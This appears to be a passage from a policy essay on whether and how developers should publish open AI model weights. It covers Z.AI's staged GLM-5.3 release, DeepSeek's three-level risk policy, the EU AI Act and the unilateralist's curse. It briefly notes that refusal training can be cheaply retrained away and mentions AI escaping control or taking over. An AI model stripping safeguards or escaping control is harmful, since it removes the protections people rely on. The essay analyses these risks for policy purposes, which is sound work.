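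The results help a developer decide how capable a model can be before its weights must stay private. Suppose a developer scores hacking ability from 0 to 100 and considers 80 dangerous, and its new model scores 70. As a closed service, the model is 10 points below the limit, and the developer's filters add further protection. But if retraining can add 15 points, someone could retrain the published weights to score 85. The developer should therefore publish weights only for models that score below 65, although it could still offer the new model as a service.

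The 15 points are the weak part of this calculation because the developer has to guess what others will achieve. It can allow an extra margin but has no reliable way to work out how large that margin should be.

Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider together where people will use the model, who might misuse it, the worst it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model that is too dangerous to publish today may therefore be acceptable in two years if defences improve. Because Tse and colleagues don't offer a formula, two careful developers with the same test results may reach opposite decisions.

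### Leaving dangerous skills out

A developer can also make a model less capable of harm before publishing it, for instance by filtering its training data. Tse and colleagues mention a newer idea of training a model so that selected abilities sit in separate parts of the network. The developer could then publish the model without those parts and offer the complete version to vetted biologists as a closed service. So far, researchers have shown this only on a small scale.

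Some Chinese companies now say they limit their models' hacking skills. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced these skills in its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive material from training balances cost and effectiveness well but is not perfect.

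Outsiders who have the weights can try to reverse such a reduction in hacking skill. How long it lasts depends on whether the company trained the model to refuse or kept it from learning the techniques. Even in the second case, outsiders could train the model on the large amount of public material about hacking. An independent test could retrain the reduced models on hacking exercises and measure how quickly the skills return. Ding and Anderson report the reductions but no such test, so it is unclear how much protection the reductions give.

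### Green, yellow and red

The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.AI, dated November 2026, sorts models into three zones.

A model is in the green zone if its remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after others modify it, including by removing its safeguards. The developer can publish the weights with documentation and a way to report problems. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting sites take further measures. The developer might give the weights to vetted researchers, or run the model as a service while it considers publishing them. A model that crosses a red line, for example in hacking or biological weapons, is in the red zone, and the developer suspends or postpones its release.

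The green zone already takes into account versions without safeguards, so a developer can't move a model from yellow to green by training it to refuse more requests, unless the refusals survive retraining. The developer would have to publish a less capable model or wait for better defences.

The yellow zone has two weaknesses. Giving the weights to selected people works only if all of them keep the files to themselves, and Meta's LLaMA leaked after being shared this way. A staged release that ends with publishing the weights makes the model safer only if something improves in the meantime.

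A model can also enter the red zone after its release, for instance when someone discovers a new use for it. In that case, Tse and colleagues rely on measures by hosting sites, downstream developers and defenders, because it is too late to suspend the release.

The framework is a set of recommendations, and no regulator enforces it.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios, the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners got access first. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.AI trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The weights that people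 later downloaded include the effects of that training but not the screening and monitoring systems.

Z.AI published the weights about two weeks later, as IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* confirms. The licence requires some companies that host the model for others to pass a Z.AI security review if their revenue exceeds a certain amount. This gives Z.AI some influence over large commercial hosts but none over anyone who ignores the licence.

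The delay gave defenders some time. Z.AI says it used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, and it rated 1,097 of the flaws as medium to high severity. Ding and Anderson report that the company alerted organisations to weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights. The number of flaws and the benchmark scores Z.AI announced are the company's own figures.

Two weeks is short compared with the several months by which open models trail closed ones, and many organisations need more than two weeks to install a fix. The delay also didn't remove the danger, since GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases in Epoch AI's test.

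The timing also raises doubt about whether the evaluation could have stopped the release. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that when Z.AI announced the model, it promised full access in two weeks, although the partners had not finished their evaluation. Tse and colleagues write that Z.AI published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Both accounts can be true, but an evaluation can prevent a release only if the company is willing to miss its date, and Z.AI didn't have to show that it was.

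*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Still, a researcher at Concordia AI said that, as far as they knew, Z.AI was the first Chinese developer to publicly delay a release of weights for safety reasons. Concordia AI works with Z.AI, but the claim can be checked against earlier releases.

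### DeepSeek's three levels

In December 2025, DeepSeek released its V3.2 model without publishing any safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* called the release extremely irresponsible if the company had run no tests, but acknowledged that it might have tested the model privately. Leading Chinese developers rarely publish such tests. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites a count by the research company SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine of these developers, of which only 3.6 per cent, or about 31, came with published safety test results.

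On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy for managing systemic risks. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek asks what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. It then assigns the model to one of three levels by comparing it with other companies' models.

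| Level | Ability in the area of risk | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models | DeepSeek analyses how close the model is to a red line, applies strict safeguards and considers a staged release; its ethics committee approves |
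| L3 | At least equal to the leading models | The analysis finds a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and DeepSeek documents it internally |

The comparison is separate for each area, so a model that is mediocre overall can still reach L3 in hacking. Approval to offer a model through DeepSeek's website or API doesn't permit publishing its weights, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains. 刘 (2026) adds in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that before publishing any model, DeepSeek will test it without the filters that protect its own service.

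DeepSeek withholds the weights of an L3 model if it can't establish the safety margin. At any level, it will not release a model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek's alternatives include pausing the release, switching to another version of the model and removing dangerous abilities.

Because the levels are relative, they don't directly measure danger. Suppose a model that scores 100 or more on some hacking test could help cause a catastrophe. The strongest open model scores 80 and the best closed models score 120. A new DeepSeek model that scores 105 would be only L2, despite being past the dangerous point. The stricter rule for L3 wouldn't apply, so the release decision would depend entirely on the red-line analysis and the committee.

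Outsiders will find it hard to check that analysis. DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement, and the safety margin need only be documented internally. The committee has at least seven members from the company's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it invites outside experts when it considers this necessary. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

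The policy requires DeepSeek to estimate a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. Its files should therefore at least show a series of small increases, which judging each release on its own could miss.

DeepSeek has adopted a policy and set up a committee, but Exame reports that it has not announced that any particular model will be closed. DeepSeek also commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate a recent version of its V4 Pro model, and the results came out in November. V4 Pro has therefore had more outside scrutiny than V3.2 had, but the evaluation covers only one model, and DeepSeek chose the evaluator. The policy will not be seriously tested until DeepSeek has an L3 model that it would profit from publishing.

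### Alibaba's flagship and China's draft export rules

According to Ding and Anderson, Alibaba has kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model private. They discuss this alongside the companies that reduced their models' hacking skills. But a company can also keep its best model closed in order to sell access to it, so the decision alone is weak evidence of concern about safety.

These steps followed draft rules, published by China's Ministry of Commerce in October 2026, that would ban the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical national infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Language models that the government considers "world-leading" could also face restrictions on use abroad. Anyone in the world can download published weights, so if the final rules treat publication as export, an export ban on a model would in practice ban its open release.

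The rules may be meant mostly to protect China's hacking ability rather than to prevent a catastrophe. Charles Li, chief analyst at TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees this ability as a strategic asset. A rule that keeps a model with this ability in China protects the asset, but people in China can still run the model, and an irrecoverable catastrophe that began there would affect everybody.

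### What the law can reach after publication

A court or regulator can order a hosting site to take down weights. It can require cloud companies to check who rents enough chips to run the largest models, and hold a clinic responsible for continuing to use a model it knows gives dangerous advice. It can also stop the developer from publishing the next version. But it can't act against a copy that nobody knows about, and it has little power over a user in a country that won't cooperate.

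After the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, people discovered that it could produce sexual images of children. Transformer reports that the model was eventually taken down but still circulates widely. Few kinds of images are illegal in so many countries, so a takedown is unlikely to work better for a model whose harmful uses are less obvious.

The EU AI Act applies before and after publication. It exempts free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, try to reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. Some of these duties are less useful after publication, because protection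 against theft serves no purpose once anyone can download the weights, and a developer can report only the incidents it hears about.

The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine can't undo a release, but the prospect of one gives the developer a reason to test its models beforehand.

Tse and colleagues note that the Act can also make a downstream actor responsible, because someone who significantly changes a model's abilities or systemic risk becomes the provider of the modified model. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, the usual sign of such a change is that it took more than a third of the original model's training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person could make a model much more dangerous without meeting this criterion. Other laws might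 still apply, but Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm.

American export controls have an even larger gap, because they generally don't apply to technology that is already public. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted published weights, so a company that was refused a licence could still have posted its weights online for everyone. In May, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

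Controls on chips work at an earlier stage, since a country with fewer advanced chips will find it harder to train a leading model or run many copies of one. They haven't stopped Chinese developers from publishing powerful models, and Z.AI has said it trained some of its models on chips from Huawei. The American government now reviews leading models as part of their release, but *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* describes the government's approach to open models as a big remaining question.

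### Whether to restrict before the first serious harm

Supporters of restriction argue that society can't safely learn from experience which model was too dangerous to publish. Transformer calls on developers to identify the point at which models become dangerous before anyone openly releases one that has reached it. It adds that careless releases make restraint harder elsewhere, because American companies can ask why they should hold back if dangerous models will exist anyway.

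One objection is that precaution burdens open developers most. A university group trying to show that its model is safe, for example, could hardly match the computing budget of OpenAI's worst-case tests. Tse and colleagues partly answer this by recommending much lighter measures for models well below the frontier. That would help most universities, but not small companies that have nearly caught up with the leaders, and such companies do the most to keep the market competitive.

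Concentration of power is itself a danger. If a few companies and governments keep the most capable models to themselves, everyone else depends on their goodwill, and one of them, or an AI that escapes their control, can more easily overpower the rest. Restricting releases can therefore reduce the number of critical attempts while making the remaining ones harder to resist. Which effect is larger depends partly on how long the restrictions last. If companies publish their models after a year, others can still partly catch up.

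Restrictions would also hinder safety research, some of which requires the weights. Developers could give vetted researchers access, as Tse and colleagues recommend for the yellow zone. But the developer would then choose who studies its model, and might turn away the people most likely to criticise it.

Scott Alexander would wait for a first serious harm before restricting open weights. This would keep their benefits for as long as they prove safe, but it relies on early misuse giving the warning he expects. Even if that warning comes, a restriction can't undo earlier releases. Suppose a model that makes serious attacks possible comes out in January, the first such attack happens in September, and a law takes effect the following March. The law can't remove that model, or any stronger one that developers published in those 14 months.

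Waiting for the first serious harm before restricting open-weight releases is reasonable if that harm comes well before an irrecoverable one, and if the models already public by then couldn't cause irrecoverable harm. That is more plausible for hacking than for engineered pathogens or an AI takeover. Governments could respond faster by agreeing in advance what event would trigger restrictions and what the restrictions would be.

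### When several developers can each decide

Even a developer that decides wisely may not prevent a release if others have similar models. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group in which any member can take a certain step alone. All the members want what is best for everyone, but each may misjudge whether the step is good. The step happens if even one member favours it, so the most optimistic member decides the outcome. A larger group is more likely to include someone who is far too optimistic.

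Suppose publishing a model would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Each developer's estimate has a random error drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A developer publishes if its estimate is above zero, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one developer publishes grows with the number of developers, just as the chance of at least one failure grew with the number of derivatives.

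| Developers with such a model | Chance that at least one publishes it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

If one of five developers decides never to publish, the chance of a release falls only from 58 to 50 per cent. If another developer publishes a month later, the first one's restraint does little more than delay the critical attempts.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that members of such a group should be more reluctant to act alone than their own judgement suggests. A developer about to publish could ask why the others, with similar models, have not. In the example, if all five publish only when their estimate is above about 0.83 instead of zero, the chance of a release falls back to 16 per cent. A good release, with a true value of +1, would still happen more than 98 per cent of the time, because only one of the five has to decide to publish.

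Real developers differ from this model. If they all rely on the same tests and make the same mistake, the chance of a release stays at 16 per cent however many there are. But companies also publish AI models to win customers and prestige, so one may release an AI model that it suspects is harmful on balance. A developer with a long lead can prevent a release by holding back, but only until another developer catches up.

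Developers also influence one another. If one explains publicly why it has withheld a model, others may reconsider releasing theirs, but if it releases the model, others can more easily do the same. Under DeepSeek's policy, a rival's release can raise the baseline set by the strongest open model, so a DeepSeek model that was L2 a week earlier may then need to meet only the L1 conditions.
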